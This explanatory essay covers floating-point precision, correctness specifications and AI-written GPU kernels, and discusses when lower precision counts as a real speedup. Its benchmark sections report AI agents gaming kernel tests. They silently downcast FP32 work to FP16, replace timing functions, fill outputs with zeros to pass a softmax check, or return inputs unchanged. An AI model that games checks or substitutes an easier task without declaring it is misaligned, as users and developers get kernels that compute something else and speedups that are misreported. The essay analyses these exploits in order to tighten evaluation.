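# When reduced precision and approximation count as a speedup, and when they change the task

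## What must a faster program keep the same?

A numerical program can become faster in two ways. It can do the same computation with less waste, for instance by fetching each number from memory once instead of three times. Or it can compute something slightly different that takes less work, by rounding numbers more coarsely, leaving out terms that hardly matter, or replacing an exact method with an approximate one. Both kinds of change can pass the same test. Telling them apart used to concern mainly specialists in numerical software, but it matters more widely now because AI agents write and tune a growing share of this code, and developers score and train those agents on how fast their code runs.

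### Kernels and speedups

Most of this work concerns GPU kernels. A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it and carries out one numerical operation, such as matrix multiplication, or a few operations fused into one. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) gives a sixteen-line textbook example. The main processor launches a grid of blocks, each with 1,024 threads. Each thread finds its cell of the output matrix, multiplies the matching row and column entry by entry, and writes the sum of the products. Kernels in real use are far more complicated, because their speed depends on how the threads share memory and divide the work.

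The usual measure of success is the speedup, the running time of a baseline divided by the running time of the new kernel. A speedup of 2 means half the time. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks, turns this into a score for language models. Each task consists of a plain implementation in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster replacement. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, feed five random inputs to both programs, compare the outputs, time both, and report

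fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (number of tasks).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the post that introduced the benchmark, recommends kernel writing for agents and reinforcement learning because the feedback is automatic and measurable, so no human has to read the code. In early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Martínez and Sorensen write that by June 2026 most frontier models could easily pass most of KernelBench, and interest had moved from whether models can write kernels to how fast the kernels run.

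Accuracy enters the formula only as pass or fail. A kernel that barely passes the comparison counts the same as an equally fast one that agrees to the last digit. The result therefore depends heavily on the definition of "correct", which is less obvious for computer arithmetic than it sounds.

### Floating-point numbers

Computers cannot store most real numbers exactly. They store approximations in a floating-point format, which works like scientific notation: 3,450 becomes 3.45 × 10³, where 3.45 is the significand (or mantissa) and 3 the exponent. Hardware uses powers of two instead of ten. In the notation of *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, a floating-point number has the form

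y = ± m × 2^(e − t),

where the significand m is a whole number below 2^t, t is the precision in bits, and e is the exponent. More exponent bits widen the range of the format. More significand bits bring neighbouring numbers closer together.

When a result falls between two numbers that the format can hold, the machine normally rounds it to the nearer one. The unit roundoff, u = 2^(−t), bounds the relative error. If z lies within the format's normal range, rounding it gives z(1 + ε) with |ε| ≤ u. The bound is relative because the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the format widen as the numbers grow.

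| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest value | 5.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 2^−24 ≈ 0.00000006 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3000002 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 2^−11 ≈ 0.0005 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3007813 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 2^−11 ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 | 5.3007813 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 2^−8 ≈ 0.004 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2^−4 ≈ 0.06 | 448 | 5.5 |
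| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2^−2 = 0.25 | 6 | 6 |

The precision t is one more than the number of stored bits because the leading bit of a normal number is always 1 and need not be stored. The ranges of the 16-bit formats and FP32 come from *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018). The figures for the two smallest formats come from Shi (2026), *Beyond atol and rtol*, a paper on testing low-precision kernels. FP4 can hold only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, so programs keep FP4 numbers in blocks of 16 or 32 that share a scale factor. TF32 inputs are ordinary FP32 numbers, which the GPU's matrix units cut to 10 stored bits just before multiplying. The units then add the products in FP32.

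Floating-point addition is not associative. Because results are rounded, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with the numbers 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. Adding the first two gives 10^20, because the format lacks the precision to keep the 0.1, and adding −10^20 then gives 0. If the two large numbers are added first, the answer is 0.1. In another example from the post, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

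A fast kernel almost has to add numbers in a different order from a plain one, because it splits long sums among many threads. Thinking Machines report that running one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gave identical bits each time, so the hardware is not behaving randomly. But when they computed the first row of a product alone and then as part of a 2,048-row batch, the two results differed by up to 1,669. (The inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so each entry summed 4,096 products as large as a million.) For the same reason, Martínez and Sorensen's textbook kernel failed a KernelBench task because its output differed from the reference by 53.5. The task sums about a million products per output, and the kernel adds them from left to right. When they switched to Kahan summation, which keeps track of the digits lost to rounding in a second variable, the difference fell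 to about 0.03. The textbook kernel had therefore computed the right function, though probably less accurately than the reference.

Requiring bit-for-bit equality works for operations that never round, such as taking a maximum or setting negative values to zero. Martínez and Sorensen could prove exact equality for 14 of the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench. But for operations that do round, such as matrix products, convolutions and averages, this requirement would reject nearly every legitimate optimization, so it cannot be the general test.

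### What a specification can fix

If a faster program may produce different bits, a specification has to state what must stay the same, but few kernels have a written one. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) describes four programs that could all accurately be labelled "FP8 kernel". One adds up its products in FP16, another adds them up in FP32, a third switches to BF16 without notice for awkwardly shaped matrices, and a fourth always computes part of its work in FP32. According to Veit, their results agree to about one part in a hundred at best. He calls the undocumented choices behind such disagreements the "claim-scope gap", and proposes a written contract for each kernel that specifies, among other things, the permitted inputs, the computation that defines the right answer, the tolerance and how to measure it.

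The most basic thing to fix is the function in exact arithmetic, that is, the formula the program would compute if no number ever needed rounding. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, built a tool named Volta around this idea. It runs two kernels on symbols in place of numbers, derives a formula for every output, and decides whether the formulas agree over the real numbers. Their opening example is softmax, a step in every large language model that turns a list of scores into positive weights with sum 1:

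y_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j).

Fast implementations of softmax first subtract the largest score M from every score x. This multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^(−M), which cancels, so the function is the same and Volta can confirm it. The two programs still behave differently on a machine. In FP32, e^x overflows once x passes about 88, so the version without the subtraction fails on large scores that the other version handles.

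However, equality over the real numbers puts no limit on rounding error. Shi points out that Volta abstracts away conversions between number formats, so a kernel could convert its inputs to FP8 and keep the same formula. Martínez and Sorensen use machine-checked proofs that have the same limitation. For 86 of the 100 tasks, the two prove that the result approximates the right formula but don't quantify how closely.

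A formula also needs a domain. The textbook kernel above gives correct results only if the number of output cells is a multiple of 1,024, because the launch code rounds the number of blocks down. For a 100 × 100 result, it would start nine blocks and leave the last 784 cells unwritten. KernelBench tests that task on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, where the error doesn't appear because the cell count is a multiple of 1,024. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) finds that a whole family of published benchmarks also checks each kernel at one fixed shape on a small sample. Input values matter as well as shapes. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a kernel that omits a clipping step (a cap on extreme values) may look fine on test inputs and still lower the model's accuracy. The Stanford lab deliberately checked only fixed shapes because it wanted specialized kernels, which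 are faster. Such a narrow domain is a problem only if it isn't stated.

A precision plan specifies the number format of each stored value and each running sum. A typical plan for a normalization kernel reads the inputs in BF16, converts them to FP32, sums them in FP32 and stores the result in BF16. Shi uses such plans to define correctness. The reference gives the formula, and the plan prescribes every rounding, the format in which each sum accumulates, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential. A correct implementation is any program that evaluates the formula with the prescribed roundings, using any order of summation and any division into blocks. It may also fuse a multiplication with the following addition, which skips one rounding. A program that adds a rounding, for example by storing partial sums in a smaller format, is not correct under this definition.

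Adding 4,096 ones one at a time in BF16 gives 256. The total stops growing there because the next number BF16 can represent is 258, so 257 is halfway between the two and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 256. Adding the same ones in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 4,096. Both programs are correct implementations of a plan with a BF16 running sum, but the one that returns 256 is wrong if the plan has an FP32 running sum, because every order of addition then gives 4,096.

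Finally, a specification may require only an outcome, for example that a model trained with the new code reaches a certain loss (the model's average prediction error).

### Accuracy and parity

Shi distinguishes two ways a program's output can be close to the right answer. Accuracy is closeness to the exact mathematical result, while parity is closeness to the output of a trusted implementation. Parity treats some of that implementation's rounding steps as part of the function, but it allows sums to be computed in any order and does not require identical bits.

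A kernel can be much more accurate than the implementation it is tested against. A normalization kernel from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library, returned 0.00146484 for one gradient value. The correct value, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, was about 0.00146491. PyTorch's BF16 version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so a test that compares the kernel with PyTorch reports an error that comes from PyTorch. In another case, Liger-Kernel's maintainers added a rounding step to a kernel to match the Hugging Face implementation, although the kernel had been more accurate without it.

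That change was defensible, since somebody who wants to reproduce a published model's behaviour may well prefer its rounding to more accurate rounding. But a comparison against a low-precision reference can establish only that the outputs moved away from the reference, not that they got worse.

### Judging by usefulness alone

Some people would say that matching the reference's output is only a proxy for what matters, which is whether the model still does its job. If a faster softmax kernel lets the model do that job equally well, they would call it a better kernel, even if its output differs in the fifth digit. The Stanford lab leaned this way when it set KernelBench's original tolerance at 0.01 and described it as "a generous threshold enabling precision changes and alternative algorithms". On this view, the reference deserves no special status, because it may be the less accurate program,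 as in the gradient example, and its rounding usually reflects a library's defaults more than anyone's considered choice.

This argument has considerable merit, but the evidence on how rounding affects finished models both supports and weakens it. Veit cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who ran one 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems under twelve set-ups that differed only in the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. Accuracy varied by 9.15%. The outputs diverged on 96.6% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32. In practice, then, the reference itself changes with the set-up, which supports the argument from usefulness. But differences in the last digits evidently do affect the final answers, so it is risky to assume they are harmless.

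What a faster program must keep the same probably depends on whether its final purpose is known and measurable when someone accepts the kernel. A team training one model to one target can measure whether the model reaches it. Someone writing a library kernel can't make that kind of measurement, because strangers will use the kernel in models that don't exist yet, alongside other approximate kernels whose errors add to its own. About the only promises worth making for a library kernel are therefore that it matches the reference and follows the precision plan. Where the purpose can be measured, it is a good specification, but the baseline should then be allowed to use the same approximations.

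### Five questions about a speedup

Any claimed speedup can then face the same five questions.

1. Is the function the same in exact arithmetic? A reordered sum qualifies, and so does softmax with the maximum subtracted. A kernel without its clipping step does not.
2. On which inputs? This covers shapes as well as values, and includes those that the test never samples.
3. To what accuracy, and measured against what? The answer needs a precision plan or an error bound, and a choice between the true mathematics and a trusted program.
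4. Did the baseline have the same freedoms? If the new kernel multiplies in TF32 and the baseline in full FP32, the ratio of their times mixes the change of format with whatever the programmer achieved. A matched baseline takes the format out of the comparison.
5. Did whoever made the change declare it?

The last question identifies task substitution, which means replacing the specified computation with an easier one that passes the correctness check, without saying so. In a crude example found by Martínez and Sorensen, a kernel that only fills the output with zeros passes KernelBench's softmax task. Veit describes a subtler example, an attention kernel that computes its softmax in FP16 where the contract requires FP32. It passes a few spot checks but gives wrong results on large inputs. If its author had written "softmax in FP16" at the top, the user could have weighed the loss of accuracy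 against the gain in speed.

Task substitution can happen without any intent to deceive. Martínez and Sorensen re-ran five generated matrix-multiplication kernels that had failed KernelBench's check and traced the failures to a default setting. The kernels were written in Triton, a GPU programming language that, on recent NVIDIA hardware, multiplies FP32 inputs in TF32 unless the programmer specifies otherwise. All five passed when set to use full FP32 multiplication, but they ran considerably slower. Martínez and Sorensen call the TF32 version an equally defensible "numerical contract". That seems right if the task specifies only FP32 inputs. If it also requires FP32 multiplication, the original kernels did an easier task than the one specified, even if nothing in their code shows it.

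## When is lower-precision arithmetic a genuine speedup?

Martínez and Sorensen's five Triton kernels got much of their speed from a number format that a reader of the task might not have expected. Whether such a gain is genuine depends on whether the specification allows the extra rounding and whether the baseline was allowed it too. Some programs avoid the problem by doing most of their work in a lower-precision format and then recovering full accuracy by other means.

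### Why fewer bits run faster

Lower-precision formats save time in two ways. A BF16 number takes half the bytes of an FP32 number, so the same memory connection can deliver twice as many numbers per second. Recent NVIDIA GPUs also have tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of matrices at a time and generally run faster when each number has fewer bits.

NVIDIA (2023) lists peak rates for the H200, a data-centre GPU, in its datasheet. According to a footnote, the rates for these tensor-core formats are "with sparsity", meaning that half the entries of one matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern and the hardware skips them. Ordinary matrices can reach only half the listed rate, so the table below uses the halved figures. Its last column gives the time that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, about 137 billion operations, would take at that rate.

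| Format of the multiplication | Peak rate, ordinary matrices (trillion operations per second) | Time for one product |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, without tensor cores | 67 | 2.05 ms |
| TF32 | 495 | 0.28 ms |
| BF16 or FP16 | 990 | 0.14 ms |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 0.07 ms |

NVIDIA gives the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second. At that speed, moving all three matrices in FP32 takes about 0.04 ms, so the arithmetic takes most of the time and the format largely determines how long the product takes. Adding two matrices involves so little arithmetic that memory traffic determines how long it takes, and halving the bytes can at best double the speed. TF32 doesn't speed up addition, because its inputs still occupy 32 bits in memory.

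### Where a kernel can round

A matrix product can use lower precision in four places: the stored inputs, the products, the running sums and the outputs. The resulting error depends greatly on which of these is rounded. Each output is a sum s = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. Rounding the inputs changes each factor by a relative error of at most u, and so each term by about 2u at most. The total error is therefore at most about 2u × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, however long the sum is. Rounding the output adds one more relative error of at most u.

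Multiplying low-precision numbers often introduces no rounding error. Two FP16 numbers have 11 significant bits each, so their product has at most 22, which fits in FP32's 24. A tensor core that multiplies FP16 inputs and adds the products in FP32 therefore rounds only when it adds.

The running sum is where errors pile up, because the machine rounds after every addition:

ŝₖ = (ŝₖ₋₁ + xₖyₖ)(1 + εₖ), with |εₖ| ≤ u.

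The first term passes through every later rounding. If all these errors push the same way, they add up to about nu. Shi quotes the textbook bound, which holds as long as nu is below 1:

|ŝ − s| ≤ nu / (1 − nu) × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|.

Rounding errors rarely all push the same way. If they behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, they partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do, and the total grows with √n:

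|ŝ − s| ≤ about λ√n u × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, with probability at least about 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2).

The number λ sets the confidence level and is about 5.2 for 4,096 terms and 99% confidence. The next table shows the sizes for a sum of that length, relative to Σ|xᵢyᵢ| and omitting λ.

| Format | Rounding both inputs (2u) | Running sum, worst case (nu) | Running sum, random errors (√n u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0000001 | 0.00024 | 0.000004 |
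| FP16 | 0.001 | 2, so no bound | 0.03 |
| BF16 | 0.008 | 16, so no bound | 0.25 |

A kernel that rounds its inputs to FP16 but adds in FP32 has an error of at most about 0.001. If it also adds in FP16, errors thirty times as large are common, so in long sums the format of the running sum matters most.

Even the √n estimate can understate the error, because it assumes that rounding errors average to zero. Shi notes that this assumption fails on structured inputs, such as the 4,096 ones whose BF16 total stuck at 256. Sums of random inputs can stall too. When a kernel adds 16,384 random numbers between 0 and 1 in FP16, one at a time, the total stops increasing at 2,048, although it should be near 8,192. Splitting the sum into short blocks helps a good deal, since each number then passes through fewer additions.

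Adding in FP32 can be slower than adding in FP16. In *Slow fp16 GEMM on 4090*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user cites the documented rates of the RTX 4090, a consumer GPU: 330 trillion FP16 operations per second with FP16 sums and 165 trillion with FP32 sums. The user measured 169 trillion in PyTorch, which uses FP32 sums. The user reported that switching to FP16 sums made a 7-billion-parameter language model 40% faster end to end, though no one has replicated that measurement, and raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 0.009. A reply warned that pure FP16 multiplication had caused convergence problems in the past. Both may be right, since convergence matters during training and the user was running a model that had already been trained.

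*CUDA-L2* (2025), a paper on using reinforcement learning to write matrix-multiplication kernels, calls FP16 and FP32 sums "both valid choices for FP16 inputs". That describes practice fairly, but it means that "FP16 matrix multiplication" can refer to two different tasks, one of which can run twice as fast as the other. A specification that fixes only the input format leaves open the precision of the sums, which is the more important choice.

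### An FP32 kernel that multiplies in FP16

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which built KernelBench, has published kernels that use this sort of freedom. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* presents five of them, found by a search in which OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas and wrote many variants of each. The lab reports that on an L40S GPU, matrix multiplication ran at 101.3% of PyTorch's FP32 speed, a convolution at 179.9%, and a normalization layer at 484.4%.

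In the printed code, the convolution kernel reads FP32 inputs and weights, rounds both to FP16, multiplies them on tensor cores, adds the products in FP32 and returns an FP32 result. The post doesn't print the matrix-multiplication kernel's code, so it's unclear how that kernel works.

The lab also published the steps of the search. PyTorch took 1.41 ms for the convolution, and the first generated version took 7.02 ms. Switching to FP16 tensor cores later cut the time from 7.54 to 3.46 ms. Most of the steps after that concerned indexing and data movement. In round 11, the model proposed removing a "hi/lo" split, which keeps more digits than FP16 can hold, "if the resulting accuracy is acceptable". The version without the split ran slightly slower than the previous one, but the final version, which took 0.795 ms, also omits it.

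The test for "acceptable" was KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01. A rough calculation shows that rounding to FP16 would pass this test even in the worst case. Each output of this convolution sums 363 products. PyTorch's default initial weights for such a layer average about 0.026 in size, so with inputs no larger than 1, Σ|xᵢyᵢ| is at most about 9.5. Rounding both factors to FP16 changes the sum by at most a thousandth of that, or 0.009.

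This result is legitimate under the lab's rules, which accept lower precision within the tolerance, and nobody has secretly changed the task. But the rules are lenient. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that in real applications engineers also judge kernels by the performance and training stability of the whole model, or apply tighter tolerances.

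The 179.9% figure is harder to interpret because the post doesn't state whether PyTorch's convolution was allowed to use TF32. When both programs used FP16, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's generated matrix multiplication reached 52% of PyTorch's speed, and its attention kernel reached 9%. The lab suggests that FP32 gains may come more easily because vendors put less effort into optimizing FP32 on recent hardware. Part of the advantage over an FP32 baseline therefore probably comes from the baseline being less optimized.

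### An exploit that the rules permit

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, are more suspicious of the same technique. Their benchmark, built at NVIDIA, has 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models, 79 of them mainly in FP32. The team ran AI agents on all the tasks to produce strong baselines and recorded how the agents cheated. The most common exploit, which the paper calls a precision downgrade, was to compute in a lower-precision format such as FP16 and convert the result back to FP32. It appeared in 259 kernels, which were 6.4% of all submissions and 44% of the 589 that the team rejected. The second most common exploit, replacing the timing functions, appeared in 134 kernels.

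Yet the same paper allows downcasting when the input and output formats match and the result meets tight tolerances, on the grounds that some problems don't need all 32 bits. The first condition can't separate the exploit from the permitted technique, because the paper's definition of the exploit includes converting the result back to FP32, which makes the formats match. Only the tolerance distinguishes them, so the same kernel can be an exploit on one task and an optimization on another.

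One reason to draw the line this way is that someone who runs a kernel receives its outputs and has little reason to care how it produced them. A ban on low-precision formats would also forbid methods that use FP16 internally and still return results of FP32 quality. Required accuracy also varies from task to task. Lin and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each workload by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, finding the absolute tolerance those runs require, and adding a 25% margin.

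But a tolerance check covers only the outputs tested. FP16 cannot represent finite values above 65,504, so a kernel that passes on inputs of ordinary size can return infinity on an FP32 input of 100,000. Users can reasonably expect an FP32 kernel to handle that input. The calibration also measures only how the reference behaves, not how much error the surrounding model can tolerate.

Lower-precision arithmetic can't be both an exploit and permitted on the same task, since it is an exploit only if the task required FP32 arithmetic. A written precision plan for each task would settle which it is. An agent that used FP16 multiplication with FP32 sums would be following instructions if the plan allowed it, but violating them if the plan required FP32 products, even if the outputs passed. Without such a plan, an agent can find out what a task permits only by submitting a kernel and seeing whether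 it passes, which gives it a strong incentive to try the smaller format first.

The benchmark's scoring does limit what a downcast can earn. Its baselines come from agents working under the same checks, so they could use permitted downcasting too. The score also refers to an estimated minimum running time for the hardware:

T = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth).

Both parts of the estimate depend on the number format. If the estimate assumes the task's format, a kernel that uses a smaller format can finish in less than the estimated minimum time. Under the benchmark's rules, any such result is grounds for an audit.

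### Giving the baseline the same format

A downcast within the tolerance still needs a fair comparison before it counts as a speedup. The clearest evidence comes from *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Stanford. *KernelBench-Verified* tested seven models on KernelBench's three levels: single operations, short chains of operations, and whole model architectures. Everything ran on H200 GPUs. Each model had five attempts per task, each from the standard prompt without feedback, and the fastest correct attempt counted.

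Zhang and colleagues switched on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline, which usually runs in full FP32 even though one line of code lets PyTorch multiply FP32 matrices in TF32. They also added hidden tests that scale or negate the inputs, mainly to catch kernels that skip work, such as one that returned its input unchanged because every test value was positive. The output tolerance was 0.001.

With both changes, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and no model averaged above 1 at any level. (All these averages are geometric means over the tasks a model solved.) At Level 2, where matrix multiplications take much of the time, the TF32 baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests reduced it to 0.85. At Level 1, the hidden tests alone reduced it from 1.37 to 1.17, and adding the TF32 baseline reduced it to 0.90.

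The paper also counts the tasks that each change affected. A task counted as affected by the baseline change if at least one model's speedup on it fell by half or more, and as affected by the hidden tests if at least one kernel that had passed the ordinary test failed them.

| Level | Baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single operations) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
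| 2 (chains of operations) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3 (whole models) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All 250 tasks | 53 | 29 | 6 | 162 |

The effect of the baseline follows from how a speedup is defined. Any speedup over an FP32 baseline splits into two factors:

(FP32 baseline time / kernel time) = (FP32 baseline time / TF32 baseline time) × (TF32 baseline time / kernel time).

GPT-5.5's 1.67× speedup at Level 2 is approximately the product of two factors, 1.90 and 0.88. PyTorch gains the factor of 1.90 from the one-line switch to lower precision, which requires no new kernel. The model's own contribution is the factor of 0.88, which is a slowdown. A speedup from lower precision can't count as the agent's gain if the baseline wasn't allowed to use that precision.

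The split has a weakness, however, because its first factor is the same for every kernel, even one that multiplies in full FP32. Such a kernel does a slower, more accurate computation than the baseline it is compared with. The study changed only the baseline's timing, not the evaluation harness, so a generated kernel that called NVIDIA's matrix library in full-FP32 mode kept its old time. The study acknowledges that this change penalizes models for handing work to the library and describes the penalty as intended. For a task whose plan requires FP32 multiplication, the comparison would be mismatched in the other direction, because the baseline would use lower precision than the task allows.

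One of the paper's case studies looks like an example of this mismatch. GPT-5.5 fused the four steps after a matrix multiplication into one kernel, and the result ran at 0.21 times the speed of the TF32 baseline. The paper's explanation is that fusing these steps could save little, because they took only 0.15 ms and the multiplication took about 0.8 ms. But a small saving should leave the total near 0.95 ms, and a ratio of 0.21 implies about 4.5 ms. Multiplying in full FP32, which is about seven times slower than TF32 at peak rates, would account for the gap. The paper doesn't confirm this. If it is right, some of the fall to 0.88 came from penalizing kernels for being more accurate than the baseline.

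A cleaner comparison appears in the paper's appendix, where the authors repeated the experiment in BF16. They converted the reference and its inputs to BF16, asked the models for BF16 kernels, and relaxed the tolerance to 0.01. PyTorch uses tensor cores for BF16 by default, so neither side gets a free gain. GPT-5.5 then reached 1.63 at Level 2, 1.12 at Level 3 and 0.90 at Level 1. The Level 2 results for all seven models were:

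| Model | Speedup, FP32 task against TF32 baseline | Speedup, BF16 task against BF16 baseline | Tasks solved, FP32 → BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 1.63 | 99.0% → 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 1.24 | 96.9% → 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 1.19 | 99.0% → 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 95.9% → 75.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 96.9% → 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 94.8% → 60.8% |
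| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 | 1.08 | 94.8% → 38.1% |

Five of the seven models beat PyTorch on average when both used the same format. The averages include only solved tasks, and the models solved fewer tasks in BF16, so the two speedup columns cover somewhat different sets of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer than half as many in BF16.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to memory traffic. They argue that multiplication takes half as long in BF16, so the traffic that fusion saves makes up a larger share of the total time. But they treat that traffic as the same in both formats, even though intermediate results take half the bytes in BF16. If arithmetic and traffic both halve, their proportions hardly change. The matched baseline seems to me the better explanation, because the generated kernels and PyTorch both used tensor cores in BF16, whereas some kernels in the FP32 experiment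 probably didn't.

The paper gets some technical details wrong. It describes TF32 as having a "19-bit mantissa", but the whole number is 19 bits long, and only ten of those bits store the significand. The difference matters for the paper's claim that TF32 loses negligible accuracy, because 19 significand bits would give a unit roundoff of around a millionth instead of 0.0005. The paper also gives the H200's peak rates as 3,958 for BF16 and 1,979 for TF32. NVIDIA's specifications list those figures for FP8 and BF16. The correct rates for BF16 and TF32 are 1,979 and 989, again with sparsity. Both of the paper's figures are twice the correct values, so the ratio between them is still right. Neither error affects the measured speedups.

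### Full accuracy from low-precision units

So far, lower precision has meant a less accurate result, but a program can also use fast low-precision units and return an answer as good as the slow units would give. The "hi/lo" split that the Stanford search discarded is the simplest example. To store π this way, a program first rounds it to FP16, which gives 3.140625. It then rounds the remainder, about 0.000968, to FP16 as a second number. Together the two give 3.1415925, close to FP32 accuracy. For a product of two split numbers,

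(a + a′)(b + b′) ≈ ab + ab′ + a′b,

where the small parts carry the dash and the omitted a′b′ hardly matters. That takes three FP16 multiplications instead of one. At the H200's peak rates, three FP16 products still take less than a quarter of the time of one FP32 product, provided that the small parts don't fall below FP16's range. A kernel that keeps the split can be faster than FP32 and nearly as accurate, so its speedup is genuine even under a strict plan for the output.

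**Iterative refinement** applies a related idea to systems of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known matrix and x the unknown vector. The program makes a cheap approximate solution and then corrects it:

1. Factor A into two triangular matrices in a low-precision format. This is the expensive step.
2. Use the factors to compute a first solution x.
3. Compute the residual r = b − Ax in FP64, the 64-bit format. It shows how badly x fails the original equations.
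4. Use the old factors to solve Ad = r for a correction d.
5. Replace x by x + d, and repeat from step 3 until the residual is small enough.

The equation 3x = 1 shows why this works. Suppose the low-precision solver stores 1/3 as 0.33. The first solution is 0.33, and its residual is 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. The correction is 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0033, which gives x = 0.3333. The next round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the solver still uses 0.33, because the residual is computed accurately.

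For n equations, the factoring takes about ⅔n³ operations and each round of correction about 4n². With n = 10,000, one round takes 0.06% as many operations as the factoring, so nearly all the work runs in the fast format. The H200's peak FP16 rate is about 15 times its peak FP64 rate of 67 trillion operations per second, so the speedup on that chip is at most about 15-fold.

The main objection is that the method doesn't work for every matrix. Each round multiplies the error by roughly κu, where κ is the condition number of A (how strongly small changes in the data can change the solution) and u is the unit roundoff of the low-precision format. With FP16 factors, κ must stay well below 2,000, or the corrections may stop helping. Variants that use the factors inside a more robust solver work for larger κ but require more work per round. The number of rounds also depends on the matrix, so a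 speedup measured on easy matrices may not carry over to hard ones.

When iterative refinement fails, the residual stops shrinking, so the program can detect the failure and restart in FP64. A downcast kernel gives no such warning. I count refinement as a genuine speedup when the specification requires a solution of a given accuracy and the timing includes every correction and any restart. Some supercomputing rules specify the arithmetic itself, and under those rules refinement needs its own category.

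The **Ozaki scheme** builds FP64 matrix products from lower-precision pieces, as the hi/lo split does for FP32. One version uses the 8-bit integer units in tensor cores. It gives each row of the first matrix and each column of the second a common scale, then cuts every scaled number into seven-bit slices. The tensor cores multiply the slices as whole numbers. A product of two slices has at most 14 bits, so a 32-bit integer can add up more than 100,000 of them without rounding. The program then scales these exact sums and adds them in FP64.

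FP64 has 53 significant bits, so eight slices are enough for numbers close to the common scale. Multiplying every pair of slices would take 64 multiplications, but the products of late slices fall below the last digit that matters, so only 36 are needed. Whether this is faster than FP64 depends on the chip. The H200's integer units run about 30 times as fast as its FP64 tensor cores at peak, so 36 multiplications would take slightly longer than the FP64 product they replace. Seven slices need 28 multiplications and would roughly break even, not counting the time spent slicing, but they keep 49 bits instead of 56. On GPUs with few FP64 units, the scheme should be much faster by the same calculation.

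The common scale can also make the result less accurate. If one entry of a row is a trillion times smaller than the largest, the first slices of the small entry contain only zeros, and eight slices keep about 16 of its bits. This usually does no harm, because the large entry dominates the sum. But if the large entry is multiplied by a tiny number in the other matrix and the small entry by a large one, the two products have similar sizes, and the result has about five correct digits where ordinary FP64 would give nearly sixteen. More slices fix this but require more multiplications. An implementation can match FP64 reliably only if it first checks the spread of the numbers and, when necessary, adds slices or falls back to FP64. Tests on random matrices with entries of similar size would not reveal whether an implementation does this.

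## When does rearranging the algebra leave the computation unchanged?

Rearranging the algebra often lets a program compute the same quantity with fewer operations. The expression xz + yz takes two multiplications and (x + y)z takes one, and they are always equal over the real numbers. In floating point they round at different points and can give very different results. With x = 60,000, y = 20,000 and z = 0.5 in FP16, xz + yz gives 40,000, but (x + y)z gives infinity because x + y exceeds 65,504, the largest finite FP16 number.

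A rearrangement must be an identity over the real numbers to leave the computation unchanged, but that is not sufficient. Some of the most valuable rearrangements lose almost no accuracy, while others can lose every correct digit on inputs that a test is unlikely to include.

### Exact attention in one pass

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens (the pieces of text it reads). For each token it computes a score xⱼ for every one of N tokens, and returns an average of their value vectors vⱼ with softmax weights:

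o = Σⱼ e^(xⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

A plain implementation writes all the scores to memory, finds the largest in each row, and reads them back to compute the weights. For 8,192 tokens, each attention head (one of several copies of the step that run in parallel) produces 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Moving this table in and out of memory takes much of the time. This seems hard to avoid, because softmax needs the largest score in a row before it can start, and that score can't be found until the whole row has been computed.

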